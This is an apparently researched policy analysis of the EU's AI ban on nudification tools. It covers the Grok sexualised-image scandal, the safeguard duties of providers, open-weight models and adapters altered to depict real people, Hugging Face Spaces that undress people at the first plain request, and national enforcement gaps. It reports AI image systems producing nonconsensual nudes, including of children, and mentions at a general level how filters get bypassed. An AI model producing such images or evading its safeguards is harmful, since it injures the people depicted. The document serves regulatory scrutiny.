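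A fairer test would compare traffic from the EU with traffic from elsewhere. In October the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU and roughly 32 million from the rest of the world. If EU visits fell to 2 million while the rest stayed near 32 million, the ban would be a likely cause. If both fell by two thirds, the cause would probably be something else, such as a large site closing for other reasons or a move to phone apps. Researchers would have to follow the original ten sites and draw up a new top ten each time, or they would miss the replacements. Indicator is well placed to do this because it had already studied a top-ten sample for its article *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* drew on interviews with 11 experts and expressed some hope that efforts against the sites would begin to produce results in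 2026.

Traffic is still only a rough guide to harm. In October, two months before the audit, *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief for Agora (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), recommended that the EU measure success by prevention rather than takedowns. The number of sites still online is closer to a measure of takedowns. To measure prevention, researchers would need to know how many people become victims, and surveys are one way to find out. Indicator cited a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain in which one in five respondents said they had been the target of a deepfake nude as minors. That figure would take years to reflect the ban, because an eighteen-year-old answering in 2027 would also report what happened to her before December 2026. A survey covering only the past twelve months would show a change much sooner, though it would still miss victims who never learn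 that a deepfake of them exists.

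## Grok: which images are covered and what safeguards are enough

Unlike the ten sites in Indicator's audit, which advertise that they undress people, Grok is a general chatbot that also edits pictures. The ban can therefore apply to its provider only through the rule on inadequate safeguards. The scandal over Grok helped get the ban passed, but the ban does not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry.

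### Eleven days of edited photos

In late December 2025, X made it very easy to have Grok edit other people's photos. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a short request, and Grok would post the altered version in a public reply that she and her followers could see. Typical requests were to put her in a bikini or remove her clothes, according to LexisNexis' *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users also had Grok edit pictures of children to undress them, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes show them being hurt.

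AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, was one of several groups that tried to count the images. It collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January and used an AI model to classify them. The group found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger.

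The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January were sexualised. The New York Times looked at nine of those eleven days and arrived at 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images. The overall totals are close, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from what each counted as sexualised. CCDH included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. It also did not have the requests behind the images, so its count could include a woman's own beach photo that she had asked Grok to brighten.

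The best-known figure about children comes from the same sample. Vergnolle wrote that users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH had scaled up that figure from about a hundred sexualised images of apparent children in its sample. Chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, so "at least" is too firm. The legal category is also narrower than CCDH's, because EU law requires sexually explicit conduct or a depiction of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Even so, the low estimate of roughly 19,000 images in eleven days on one platform is appalling.

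None of the counts shows how many of the pictures would fall under the new ban, which is mainly about nudes. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) refers to "thousands of nude images", far fewer than CCDH's 3 million sexualised images, but the two figures are compatible because most sexualised images are not nudes.

X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January it stopped Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing or sexual situations, and Politis' *'X' Rated* reported that this applied to all users, including those who paid. X also announced a regional block on generating revealing images of real people, which applied only where such images were illegal. Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) described this weaker limit. X also said it had removed sexualised Grok images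 of children and banned the users who made them. Five months later, Tech Policy Press reported that Grok still generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### The case against X

Regulators in several countries acted within weeks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) mentioned investigations and other action in the UK and in Malaysia and Indonesia, which both temporarily blocked Grok. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reported that a group of 61 privacy authorities from around the world reminded companies that image generators must comply with the law.

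The EU had no ban on the tools yet, so the Commission used the Digital Services Act. In September 2025 it had asked X for information about Grok, including some antisemitic output from that summer, IT-Online reported. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation, mainly into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its service in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, traced this duty to Articles 34 and 35 of the act.

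The investigation also covers a risk assessment report that X may have had to send the Commission. A very large platform must assess the risks of a new function before launching it if the function critically changes the platform's risks, and Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026) listed this report among the points at issue. This part of the case should be comparatively simple to prove, because the Commission can check whether X sent an adequate report before it launched the functions without having to classify any images.

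The Commission can demand more information, carry out inspections, impose interim measures, accept commitments from X or find it in breach. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks child safety fears trigger DSA probe* noted that opening the case also took it away from national regulators, so victims depend on the Commission to finish it. That may be politically awkward, since Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) predicted another wave of criticism from the White House.

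On 3 December, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle still treated it as a test that the Commission had yet to pass. She asked whether Europe needed more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it already had, and argued that the Digital Services Act should have helped to prevent the scandal. The Commission has taken two decisions in an older case against X, but neither concerned sexual images. It fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and in July 2026 it was satisfied for the time being with the changes X planned in response, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026).

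The new ban does not cover what Grok did in January, because it did not apply then. It can apply to the Grok that people in the EU use now, and the Commission would enforce it, since it supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms. But under recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, officials may use information they obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If X refuses, the Commission could already hold extensive evidence about Grok's safeguards and still have to request much of it again.

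### Bikinis, lingerie and headscarves

The ban does not cover a realistic picture of a real woman in an ordinary bikini, even if a stranger made it to humiliate her, because it reveals no intimate parts. The AI Act therefore does not stop a provider from fulfilling the kind of request that became the symbol of the Grok scandal.

Whether the ban covers a picture can depend on the details of the garment. Recital 12's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, so a picture of someone in a thong could be covered when one in a fuller cut would not be. Fabric so thin that the nipples show through probably counts as revealing them. Sexualised poses are harder to classify. On any ordinary reading, a woman in a bikini who leans towards the camera is not engaged in sexually explicit activity, while a clothed woman simulating intercourse probably is. Many of Grok's pictures fell between the two.

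Other well-known cases also fall outside the ban. Tech Policy Press reported in June that AI images of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, in lingerie had put sexualised deepfakes back in the headlines. The ban would not have covered these images unless the lingerie left intimate parts exposed. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, told the same publication about AI images that show Muslim women without their hijabs. Some of these women experience this as a serious violation of their privacy, even though the images need not be sexual. Belén Luna Sanz, an advocate for women's and digital rights, said that what counts as intimate varies between cultures "and even between individuals".

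Lawmakers had good reasons to use a list of body parts anyway. A company can build a filter that detects exposed genitals, and a regulator can check whether it works, but no filter can detect what a particular woman would find intimate, because the picture doesn't contain that information. A ban on all revealing clothing would also have applied to a swimwear shop that lets customers try on bikinis virtually, unless the shop could prove that each customer had uploaded a photo of herself.

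AlgorithmWatch proposed a rule that avoids the question of what is intimate. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps and general AI systems to obtain people's consent for any content that shows them, with exceptions for artistic freedom and satire. This would have covered images that put someone in a bikini or lingerie or remove their headscarf. It would also have required anyone removing a lamp post from a birthday party photo to get consent from everyone in it. The narrower rule is easier to defend when fines can reach 7% of turnover, but it covers less than politicians suggest when they present the ban as Europe's answer to Grok.

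Women in such pictures can still use national laws on privacy and the right to one's image, and the Digital Services Act covers risks such as gender-based violence regardless of which body parts are visible. The slow case against X may therefore do more about the bikini pictures than the new ban could.

The bikini question matters less for deciding whether Grok itself would have broken the ban. A regulator would only need to show that ordinary users could repeatedly get realistic nudes of real people and that the safeguards were inadequate, without sorting 3 million pictures into lawful and unlawful ones. If the reports of thousands of nudes are right, the January version of Grok would very likely have broken the ban, although a version that reliably stopped at bikinis would not have.

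### Drawings

Grok can also produce pictures in the style of a cartoon or a painting. The ban does not apply to cartoons, so it would not cover a pupil using an image generator to draw a classmate naked as a comic character, even if everyone in the class could recognise her from her hairstyle, her glasses and her name in a speech bubble.

This exclusion protects caricature, which has made fun of the powerful with unflattering nudity for centuries. It also reflects a real difference in harm, since nobody will mistake the comic for a photograph and wonder whether the girl posed for it. She may be just as humiliated, though, and her school or a court would have to deal with it under other rules. (If the drawing is sexual enough to be child sexual abuse material, the separate prohibition may apply.)

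The harder cases are images that fall between a comic and a photo. An image in the style of an oil painting can show a believable face and body, and so can modern video game graphics. Since only the person has to look lifelike, a few visible brushstrokes should not be enough to make a picture lawful. Otherwise an operator could avoid the ban by adding a faint canvas texture to every nude.

### Who has to recognise her

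The ban covers an image only if the person in it is identifiable. Tech Policy Press explained that this test comes from the EU's privacy law, under which a face, name, location, online identifier or other distinguishing feature can identify someone. A nude of a nurse depicts an identifiable person even if only her family, friends and colleagues would recognise her, and theirs are usually the opinions she cares about most.

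A picture without a face can qualify too. An acquaintance could recognise a woman shown from the neck down by her unusual tattoo and the kitchen behind her. A body with no such clues might not be enough. Such a picture could become identifiable if somebody posts it with her name after the system generates it, but a provider could argue that nobody was identifiable from the output alone.

Luna Sanz objected that the requirement "creates a significantly higher threshold for protection of victims" and for enforcement at the level of product safety. Product safety law normally deals with the product, so an inspector who finds that a toaster gives electric shocks does not have to identify the people it could hurt. Under the nudification ban, an authority has to connect the output to real people. A victim who complains may have to tell officials that the naked woman in the picture is meant to be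 her and explain how others can tell.

Without the requirement, the ban would cover realistic nudes of adults who don't exist. Nobody could consent for an invented person, so the consent exception would never apply, and the EU would in effect have banned realistic AI pornography altogether. That is a different policy with a different justification, though some people would welcome it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, who supported the ban, asked lawmakers to exclude images of non-existent people.

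How much the threshold will hurt victims depends on the type of tool. A nudification tool starts from a photo and keeps the face, so its output nearly always shows an identifiable person, and an authority could establish this from how the tool works without finding a particular victim. The threshold is a bigger obstacle with systems that create pictures from text alone. If a user describes a colleague and gets a nude that slightly resembles her, it is debatable whether the picture shows her. Luna Sanz's objection is strongest for such pictures, although they are also the least likely to convince anyone.

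Semenzin's main concern was proof of consent. She said that whoever creates or shares the images should have to prove they had consent, so that victims do not have to prove they never gave it after the pictures have spread. The final text partly meets this demand. Providers of systems intended for intimate images must be able to demonstrate consent, but the ban has no equivalent rule for the person who orders the picture. The question seldom arises for a general chatbot such as Grok, because the simplest safeguard is to refuse all such pictures, even when the person shown has consented.

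### What a provider can do

Recital 12 gives examples of measures that providers could take, so a provider can leave some out if the rest are adequate.

| When the measure works | Measures named in recital 12 | What they could do about a request to undress a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Data cleaning, refusal training | The developer removes unsuitable images from the training data and trains the model to decline such requests. |
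| When the request arrives | Safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, usage restrictions | Standing instructions and a filter on incoming text stop the request. The provider can also switch off editing for photos of real people. |
| Before the user sees the result | Output controls, content classification and filtering | Separate software checks the finished picture for nudity and withholds it. |
| After misuse | Abuse detection, notice and action | The provider notices an account that keeps trying, and acts when a victim reports a picture. |

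Several layers of safeguards are better than one because they fail for different reasons. A text filter may let an innocent-looking request through, but software that examines the finished picture can still recognise a naked body. X's January measures belong mostly to the later rows and to usage restrictions. After the images had spread, X limited what Grok would edit, removed pictures and banned users.

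The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the prohibited images. The recital is more lenient and accepts measures that prevent them or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, provided that the measures match the state of the art and the provider can demonstrate the effect. Neither gives a percentage. If a safeguard stopped 99 out of 100 attempts to make a nude, an app that received 1,000 such requests a year would produce 10 nudes, while a chatbot that received 3 million would produce 30,000. The likelihood per request is the same, but it would be strange to call the second result adequate. However, the recital also requires measures to be reasonable "for the specific AI system", which allows an authority to expect more from a system inside a huge social network.

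The reference to the state of the art creates a further problem, because even the best protections can be bypassed. Researchers reported in October 2026 that people could still defeat the protections in leading image models, a finding that Köver mentioned in her guide to the ban. A provider could therefore argue that its filter is no worse than anyone else's. That would not be a complete defence, since the recital requires measures that both match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Once researchers have published a weakness, it also counts as known misuse, which the provider has to take into account.

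The duty to correct misuse has no deadline. X took roughly two weeks after launching easy image editing to block it for everyone, which is a very long time for a tool that produces hundreds of thousands of pictures a day. An authority applying the ban to a similar episode could reasonably expect the provider to switch off the function within hours and repair it afterwards. According to Köver, the ban covers only the part of a general system that generates the unlawful content, so the company could keep the rest of the chatbot running.

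### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission said that its draft guidelines explain how the two bans apply and complement its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The earlier guidelines explain the older prohibitions and give examples of what each covers.

Such guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They still matter because national authorities will hesitate to fine a company that followed the Commission's advice, and a company that ignored it will struggle to argue that its safeguards are adequate. The guidelines can build on the recital's examples of lawful uses, such as try-on apps and mammograms.

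The consultation is the last good opportunity to clarify the cases the law leaves open. A company that edits photos needs to know whether sheer fabric counts as exposure and whether a sexual pose in underwear counts as sexually explicit activity. Victims' organisations will want to know what evidence is enough to show that a person is identifiable when an image doesn't include their face. The most useful addition to the guidelines would be a test of whether safeguards are adequate, which could specify how many attempts an inspector should make, which kinds of request to use, and how many nude images would mean the safeguards had failed.

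### The dispute over "reasonable and adequate"

Reclaim The Net, a website that campaigns against online censorship, considers the standard too vague and expects companies to respond by overblocking. The size of the fines does give large providers an incentive to do so.

X blocked far more than the ban requires when it stopped all users from having photos of real people edited into revealing clothing. Even a woman who wanted to see herself in a new swimsuit could no longer do so. X did this ten months before the ban applied, under pressure from regulators and public anger, so the ban's vague wording cannot have been the cause. The loss also seems minor. Blocking medical images, art or sex education would be more worrying, but the recital gives companies some explicit permission to rely on in those cases.

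Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who negotiated the law for her group, told Tech Policy Press that most AI providers will face minimal costs because they do not want these images and already have measures against them. If she is right, the law should also cause little new overblocking. But her argument assumes that the existing measures are good enough, and the October research casts some doubt on that. Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky spoke of "robust safeguards", including filters on prompts. A company might do nothing based on Gregorová's account but add more filters based on Lagodinsky's, which tends to support the complaint about vagueness.

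AlgorithmWatch was more concerned about who should be held responsible when safeguards fail. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that nobody can guarantee that users will never bypass a safeguard, and that a provider who takes reasonable precautions should not be liable for what third parties do. But they wanted security measures to be as stringent as possible, with regular tests and a way for users to report weaknesses. The final law largely follows their position.

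AlgorithmWatch would have exempted systems whose safeguards people can bypass "only with considerable effort", whereas the law's test is whether the bypass needs significant technical modification. Someone who spends three evenings typing prompts into a chatbot's ordinary text box until it produces a nude has made a considerable effort without modifying the system. Under the law, the provider has to consider such misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable. This seems right for a system with millions of users, because even if one person needs three evenings to find a method, others can then copy it in a minute.

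The case for flexible wording is that the techniques for making these images and for blocking them keep changing. If lawmakers had put the eight or so measures from the recital into the article as a fixed list, a company could have installed them all, stopped improving them and still complied in 2030, when they might be useless. A duty to match the state of the art grows stricter as safeguards improve. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, made a related point to Tech Policy Press, saying that the rule is not a strict prohibition and concerns the purpose and use of systems, "not the technology itself".

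The Commission could let companies choose their own safeguards but publish the test those safeguards must pass, and make it harder as the techniques develop. This would reassure careful providers that they need not block every image of a swimsuit, and make it difficult for careless ones to pass off a token filter as adequate. It would work best for systems like Grok, whose provider runs the model on its own servers and can quickly install a better filter. A developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot do that, so the recital allows for different corrective measures for open-source releases.

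## Stable Diffusion and Qwen: models that anyone can download

Stability AI has published the weights of Stable Diffusion, its family of image generators. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own computer. Stability AI therefore cannot install a better filter in every copy. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that users can also alter an open-weight model without the developer's oversight, and that filters are often ineffective because people can run the model without them.

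Developers can't recall an open-weight model if they find a fault in it. They can publish a better version, but the old files keep working and their owners have no reason to delete them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022. When Hawkins and his colleagues did their study more than two years later, people were still downloading it over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models. Most of them probably wanted it for something harmless, such as illustration or advertising.

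### A model is not yet a system

In the wording Jarovsky reproduces, the ban applies to an "AI system". Recital 97 of the original AI Act says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The Stable Diffusion file is a very long list of numbers, with no interface for uploading a photo. It becomes part of a system once somebody adds a program with an upload button and a place to show the result.

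The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and ability to perform many distinct tasks, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that turns text into images or video can count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, EU Reporter (2025) wrote. Developers must document general-purpose models, with exemptions for free and open-source releases that meet transparency conditions. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. But these rules don't prohibit a model on the grounds that someone could use it to make nudes.

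Lawmakers chose this deliberately. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. A medical illustrator, a swimwear shop and a nudification site can all use the same model, and often its purpose is clear only from the finished service. The drawback is that a file someone has trained to produce nudes of one particular woman is also only a model when it isn't part of a service.

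### From the developer to the website

Ding et al. (2026) mapped the supply chain behind these images, from training data through models to user interfaces. In a simple case, a company publishes an image model, a hobbyist removes its protections, and a website sells the result.

The ban hardly affects a company that publishes only a model's weights, because it is not offering a system. If the company also runs a demonstration page where visitors can edit photos, it provides a system and needs adequate safeguards. An open licence does not exempt it, because the AI Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover those that fall under Article 5.

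Under recital 12, as reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, safeguards are not expected to withstand "significant technical modification", which would normally include retraining the model to remove its protections. The company would therefore not be responsible for what the hobbyist did. It has to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how it released the system. It could publish a safer version and take the old one off its own page, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

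It is harder to say whether the ban covers the hobbyist. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked that he be liable for what he altered, and Köver reads the final rules that way. This works well if he releases a complete program, but if he uploads only the altered weights, he can argue that he too has published a model and not a system. He may also say that he wasn't doing business, since the AI Act defines placing a system on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. The ban may therefore be hardest to apply to the person who did most to turn an ordinary model into a tool for undressing women, and criminal law may have to deal with him.

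The European Commission's guidelines could help here. Its February 2025 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* have one section on open-source licences and another on general-purpose systems. The final version of the new guidelines should state clearly whether a file altered only to make prohibited images counts as a system once it comes with instructions for running it.

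The website is the easiest case. Its operator downloads the altered model, adds an upload button and a payment page, and offers the service under the site's name. That makes the operator the provider of a system intended for making nudes, so it could not avoid responsibility by blaming the hobbyist or the original developer. The case would normally go to a national authority, because recital 31 gives the AI Office exclusive responsibility mainly where the same company or group developed both the model and the system.

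### Photos sent to Qwen

At least two of the ten sites in Indicator's audit sent users' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The label comes from the sites, and an operator could have altered the model and kept its name, or used the name for a different model. The other sites may also run on open-weight models without saying so.

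Even if the label is accurate, it doesn't show that Alibaba supplied the sites or knew about them. Anyone can download the weights and run them on rented computers without signing a contract with Alibaba. If the photos instead went to a copy on Alibaba's own servers, Alibaba could cut off the customer and filter the requests, and a regulator would have good reason to ask why it had done neither. An investigator should therefore find out where the model runs before asking who trained it.

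Qwen is a small part of the wider trade in altered models. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) examined 63,288 adapters, which are small add-on files that teach an existing image model a new person, style or subject. Of the adapters, all from one large hosting site, 1.5%, or about 950, were for Qwen's image model.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the anonymous message board 4chan, found that the Stable Diffusion family was the main source of nudified images. The main source of nudified videos was Wan, another downloadable model from Alibaba, which accounted for 61% of the videos of celebrities and 71% of those of other people. This is better evidence of large-scale abuse of Alibaba's models than two labels are. It makes it fair to ask what the company tests before it publishes a model, and whether it changes anything when it learns about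 such use, though it doesn't establish that Alibaba broke the ban.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted apps to disclose which AI models they are based on. A regulator could then see whether dozens of sites use the same model and ask its developer about it. Anonymous operators would probably ignore such a rule, but the two sites in the audit gave a name for their model anyway.

### How many altered models there are

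Hawkins and his colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of specific real people. Most were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers looked more closely at about 2,000 of the variants. They found that 96% targeted women and found no sign that the women had agreed.

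The 35,000 variants cannot all be counted as nudification tools, because one that imitates an actress can also produce non-sexual images of her. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons did not generate any images. Many variants had tags or descriptions that pointed to sexual use, even though Civitai did not allow sexually explicit images of real people. The count also leaves out variants shared in private groups. The number of downloads is an equally rough guide to harm, because one person may never open the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

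*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found a similar number using a different method. It surveyed 221,304 files on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were adapters for imitating real people. The two counts must overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many files twice.

Both studies counted files that were each made to depict one person, and abusers need such files less and less. *From Celebrities to Anyone* explains that newer video tools can animate a single photo without any training on the person in it. A nudification site that passes photos to a general image editor works in much the same way. The number of models altered to depict real people could therefore fall while the number of victims rises. The new victims would be mostly women whom nobody would have bothered to train a model on.

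### What the hosting sites did

After Civitai banned all deepfake content of real people in 2025, about 5,000 of its models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to investigations cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. That is about one-seventh of the number the survey had counted, so the ban may have made many of them harder to find. Some of the rest still exist. *Monet* (2026), a study of open image models tailored for harmful services, cites an archive of Civitai models and a guide to finding deleted ones.

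Hugging Face prohibits non-consensual sexual material too, but has relied heavily on other people to report it. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, as saying the team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked journalists to report any such content they knew of, and did not answer when asked whether the company was proactively looking for it. Company executives had written elsewhere that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole", which may be true, but Hugging Face can delete the files it hosts.

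A host can't easily tell what an adapter is for from the file alone. Moderators depend largely on the uploader's description, tags and sample pictures, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes, and these can be misleading. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* found detailed training information for fewer than a quarter of the adapters it examined. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) warns that people can copy and combine adapters "before any output is ever inspected", including some that offenders have trained on images of particular children. Its method measures how the extra training changed the model, so an auditor could identify an adapter for child sexual abuse material without producing any.

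Hugging Face has no such excuse for its Spaces, which are web pages where visitors can try a model without downloading it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026) tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress an AI-generated woman. Seven did so at the first plain request. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the finished pictures.

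The researchers also set up their own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about six in ten of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. They also reported that 6.7% targeted a minor. The figures show clear demand, though they cover only visitors to a few image-editing pages, not everyone who uses Hugging Face.

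Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, concluded from this that the EU's ban would miss the point, because the tools do not have to be apps. That objection is fair for files that people download, but less convincing for Spaces, since a page with an upload box and a working image editor is a system even if nobody calls it an app. The ban can apply to whoever offers a Space in the EU, and under recital 12, providers that keep control through a web interface are expected to do more monitoring. When a user built the Space, it is less clear whether Hugging Face shares that responsibility. Either way, the Digital Services Act requires Hugging Face, as a host, to deal with reports of illegal content.

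France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. On 5 August, eight days after publishing its report, AI Forensics said it had built a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to produce such images. Since a non-profit can do this, a company that hosts the pages can hardly argue that it must wait for complaints before acting.

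### Who should be liable for an open-weight model

AlgorithmWatch warns against broad liability. A small developer, such as a university group, cannot supervise the people who download its image model. If it faced a fine whenever one of them made a nudification tool, its lawyers would tell it to stop publishing. Companies that keep their models on their own servers could carry on as before, and researchers would have to study image generators on those companies' terms.

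In October, after the ban had become law but before it applied, Shultz and colleagues, writing for Agora Digitale Transformation, recommended extending it to "the misuse of open-weight models". Their executive summary leaves open who would be liable for that misuse. If they meant the people who alter a model or build a service on it, AlgorithmWatch would largely agree, since it wanted Article 5 to apply to the new system they create. The two groups disagree only if Agora's rule would also hold the original developer liable for what others did.

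AlgorithmWatch's warning is persuasive for a university group but much less so for Alibaba, which also publishes open-weight models and can easily afford to test them first. AlgorithmWatch's Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann still asked for protections in the underlying models as well as in the services built on them. Hawkins and his colleagues acknowledge that someone with enough skill can remove such protections, but no such skill is needed if a model undresses a woman at the first plain request.

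Agora's more promising proposal would impose duties of care on intermediaries (app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars) and make them liable for "failure to prevent" abuse, on the British model. Under British bribery law, a company can be liable for a bribe paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. A similar rule for model-hosting sites would let a university keep publishing its research, while a host that never checked its most popular image editors would have to explain why. The rule would make it harder for newcomers to find a model that can be used for abuse, but it would not affect the copies people already have.

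## Belgium, Austria and Croatia: countries not yet set up to enforce the ban

National authorities are normally responsible for acting against a website that undresses people in uploaded photos using a model its operator downloaded from another developer. In Belgium, Austria and Croatia, no authority had taken on this role when the ban began on 2 December, although the AI Act required every member state to appoint one by 2 August 2025. The ban applies in all 27 member states, so offering a nudification tool in Austria has been illegal since then, but no Austrian regulator has had the task of stopping it.

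### The letter from 81 members of Parliament

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission about enforcing the ban. Lena Schilling and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens initiated the letter, and members of the Left, liberal and social democratic groups also signed it. According to Grüne's *Nudifier-Verbot startet in 7 Tagen* (2026), the letter asked the Commission to investigate from the first day whether nudification tools were still on offer, instead of waiting for complaints. The signatories also wanted infringement proceedings against countries without an authority, and permanent funding for enforcement and victims' advice services in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

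Schilling said an unenforced ban was "nothing more than a scarecrow". She named Austria, Belgium and Croatia as the last countries without an authority to enforce it and accused the Commission of failing to act.

The signatories made up about one in nine members of Parliament. An earlier Green letter on sexualised deepfakes, sent in September, had 119 signatories, according to Grüne (2026). Interest had not necessarily faded since then. Signing a call for legal proceedings is more awkward when your party may be part of a government that would face them, as Austria's social democrats are.

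### Why the three countries are late

The office of Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, told The Brussels Times that the telecoms regulator BIPT would probably enforce the ban, together with other bodies for particular sectors. Matz said this approach needed more legal work because the law had to appoint several authorities formally. She had informed the Commission of the planned structure and set aside money for BIPT's new duties. The Chamber of Representatives still has to approve the draft law and has not set a date for the vote.

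Her explanation accounts for only part of the delay. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how each country implements the AI Act, lists Finland, Slovenia and Ireland among the countries that also divided the work between several bodies. Ireland did so in 2025, Slovenia's law took effect that November, and Finland's followed in January 2026. Matz supported the ban in the negotiations between member states, but until the Chamber votes, BIPT can hire and train people but cannot fine anyone.

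Austria's governing parties had not yet agreed on the basic structure for enforcement. News.at's *Pröll* (2026) reported on 21 November that Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digital affairs, had promised a complaints body for AI by the end of the year. He said the coalition was in the final stages of intensive negotiations and that he wanted to avoid creating hundreds of authorities that would then argue over who was responsible. One of his coalition partners, the liberal NEOS, wants a single authority for all digital matters.

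The Greens' digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, said in Grüne's *Nudify-Verbot ab morgen, aber in Österreich ist niemand zuständig* (2026) that the previous government, which included his party, had already done the preparatory work, and that the present one had failed to agree for 16 months. Some preparatory work did exist, as a 2023 government plan indicated that the AI service desk at Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually become a market surveillance authority. Pröll's concern about overlapping authorities is reasonable, but he could have appointed the service desk provisionally and reorganised it later.

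In October, SOS Mitmensch, an Austrian human rights organisation, wanted to complain about deepfakes that lacked the AI labels required by the AI Act. The service desk replied that Austria still had no body to receive the complaint. SOS Mitmensch's *Wo bleibt die KI-Beschwerdestelle, Herr Staatssekretär Pröll?* (2026) describes the exchange. The complaint was not about nudes, but someone complaining about a nudification site would have received the same answer.

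Croatia has attracted much less attention. The Brussels Times published Matz's reply to the letter but none from the Croatian government. In June, the Future of Life Institute reported only that Croatia had not appointed an authority and that its state office for digital development had represented the country at a meeting of the European AI Board in 2024.

All three countries have named the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, which is a separate duty under the AI Act. Austria named 19, Belgium 20 and Croatia seven. These bodies can demand documents about high-risk AI systems, but this role does not allow them to order a nudification site to close.

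### Countries that have an authority

The list of three probably understates the problem, because an authority can exist without having the power to act. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Tech Policy Press in June that her office was "not competent to enforce the AI Act" until parliament passed the national law. It had the staff and skills, and could act under privacy law, but could not enforce the new ban. At that point the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries with all the authorities they needed, twelve that were partly ready and six that had appointed none. Bulgaria, Estonia and Greece were among the six, so if Schilling's list is right, each appointed an authority within the following five months, though those authorities may still have lacked the necessary powers.

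Conflicting accounts of Denmark show how hard it is to count the countries that are ready to enforce the ban. Berdaï named Denmark as one of the few, and a Danish law had appointed authorities in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not appointed a national supervisor and had no way for people to complain. Both accounts could be true if the 2025 law covered only some of the AI Act's rules.

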